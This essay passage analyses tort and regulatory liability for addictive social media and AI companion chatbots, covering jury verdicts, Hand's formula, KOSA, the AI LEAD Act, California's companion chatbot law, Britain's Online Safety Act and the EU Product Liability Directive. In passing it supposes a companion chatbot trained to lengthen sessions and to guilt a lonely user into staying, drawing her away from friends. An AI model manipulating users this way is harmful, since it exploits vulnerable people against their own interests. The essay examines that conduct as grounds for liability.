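A free-speech defence is stronger when a chatbot influences users through argument. If it persuades a user, with reasons she can assess, that solitude is better than company, a court that made the firm pay would be punishing it for an idea. If the chatbot picks the moment she is loneliest to make her feel guilty about leaving, the plaintiff can object to the timing and the pressure. That objection is similar to judging a preference by how it formed instead of by whether it is good.

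### Do the verdicts rest on weak science?

Critics doubt that the evidence supports the verdicts. In *Social Media and Adolescent Health* (2023), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine concluded that research didn't show that social media changes adolescents' health at the population level. Psychiatrists' main diagnostic manual doesn't list social media addiction as a disorder. The critics say a jury can blame an app out of sympathy for a suffering young woman when her family, school or genes may have mattered more.

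They also complain that the plaintiffs have relabelled editorial choices as defects. Mike Masnick, who runs the website Techdirt, asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same endless scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He thinks nobody would be addicted, so the suits are really about content. Newspapers and novelists also try to hold people's attention, so they might face similar suits.

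The plaintiffs' best reply on the science is that a small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people, and a court decides one person's case. The Los Angeles jurors heard about one woman's history, which population studies can't describe. But for the same reason, the verdict is of limited use to a regulator. In Hand's formula, the $3 million estimates the loss (L) for one user but not the probability (P) of that loss. If one user in 1,000 suffers such a loss, the expected harm is $3,000 per user, and if one in a million does, it is $3.

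The paint-drying example shows that content is necessary for the harm, but design can also matter. A slot machine that never paid out wouldn't addict anyone, yet the timing of payouts affects how addictive a machine is. The judge in Los Angeles told the jurors not to hold the companies liable for the content of the posts. It is hard to know how well the jurors separated content from design, and the appeals may depend on whether that separation is possible.

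Liability can also discourage useful products. Suppose a free companion app prevents depression in three users for every user it makes depressed. The harmed user may sue, but the company collects nothing from the three it helps, so it might withdraw the app or stop it from discussing feelings with anyone. Charging a subscription reduces this problem because people who benefit are willing to pay more.

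### Statutory duties of care

A legislature can settle some of these disputes in advance by defining what firms owe their users. The best-known American proposal is the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to design features with reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, including compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. A House version introduced in December 2025 left out the duty of care. In the Senate's version, the FTC would enforce the duty, so users couldn't claim damages for a breach.

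The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design and failure to warn. Its unusually broad definition of harm includes emotional distress and distortion of a person's behaviour that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A user whose companion app had slowly drawn her away from her friends might try to sue under that last category. She would still have to show that the app had distorted her behaviour, and a judge might not consider a preference for staying home highly offensive.

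California's companion chatbot law lets injured users recover the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. Fixed minimum damages make small claims worth bringing and can serve the same purpose as a multiplier. In the earlier example, 50 successful claims at $1,000 would cost the company $50,000, more than the $40,000 of harm. But the law covers matters such as notices and suicide prevention, so a company can comply and still train its app to lengthen sessions.

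Britain chose to rely on a regulator. Lorna Woods and William Perrin had proposed a general duty of care for social media companies, modelled on the duty that employers owe their workers. The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced this with specific duties about illegal content and children's safety. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide revenue, but the act doesn't give users a general right to damages. Fines from a regulator avoid the problem of the 95% who never recover, but they don't compensate anyone. The act also largely leaves out adults who come to prefer an app to their friends.

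### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and states that software, including AI, is a product, which American courts are still deciding case by case. But the preamble says that information, such as the contents of an e-book, isn't a product. When a chatbot's words cause harm, European courts may therefore still have to decide whether those words count as part of the product or as information.

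A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety, and a manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. If the companion app learned to make the user feel guilty for leaving, the company couldn't escape liability by showing that the app was safe when she joined.

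The directive covers psychological harm, but only "medically recognised damage to psychological health". According to its preamble, this means certified damage that affects the person's general state of health and could require treatment. A user with diagnosed depression could therefore claim, but one who is merely lonelier couldn't. The directive also doesn't cover a change of taste, because that isn't a medical condition.

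It does make causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption. Records of what the companion's maker rewarded in training, and of its experiments on users, could be decisive.

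Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the harm, the defect and who made the product. Claims normally expire ten years after the product went on the market, but the limit is 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. The longer limit could help people whose illness developed over many years of use.

The directive compensates people for their losses and provides no damages multiplier. If only 5% of injured users recovered damages, a company would still pay for only 5% of the harm. EU law lets consumer organisations bring claims on behalf of groups, which could raise that share. The group could include everyone whose depression the app had caused, but not the friends they no longer see.
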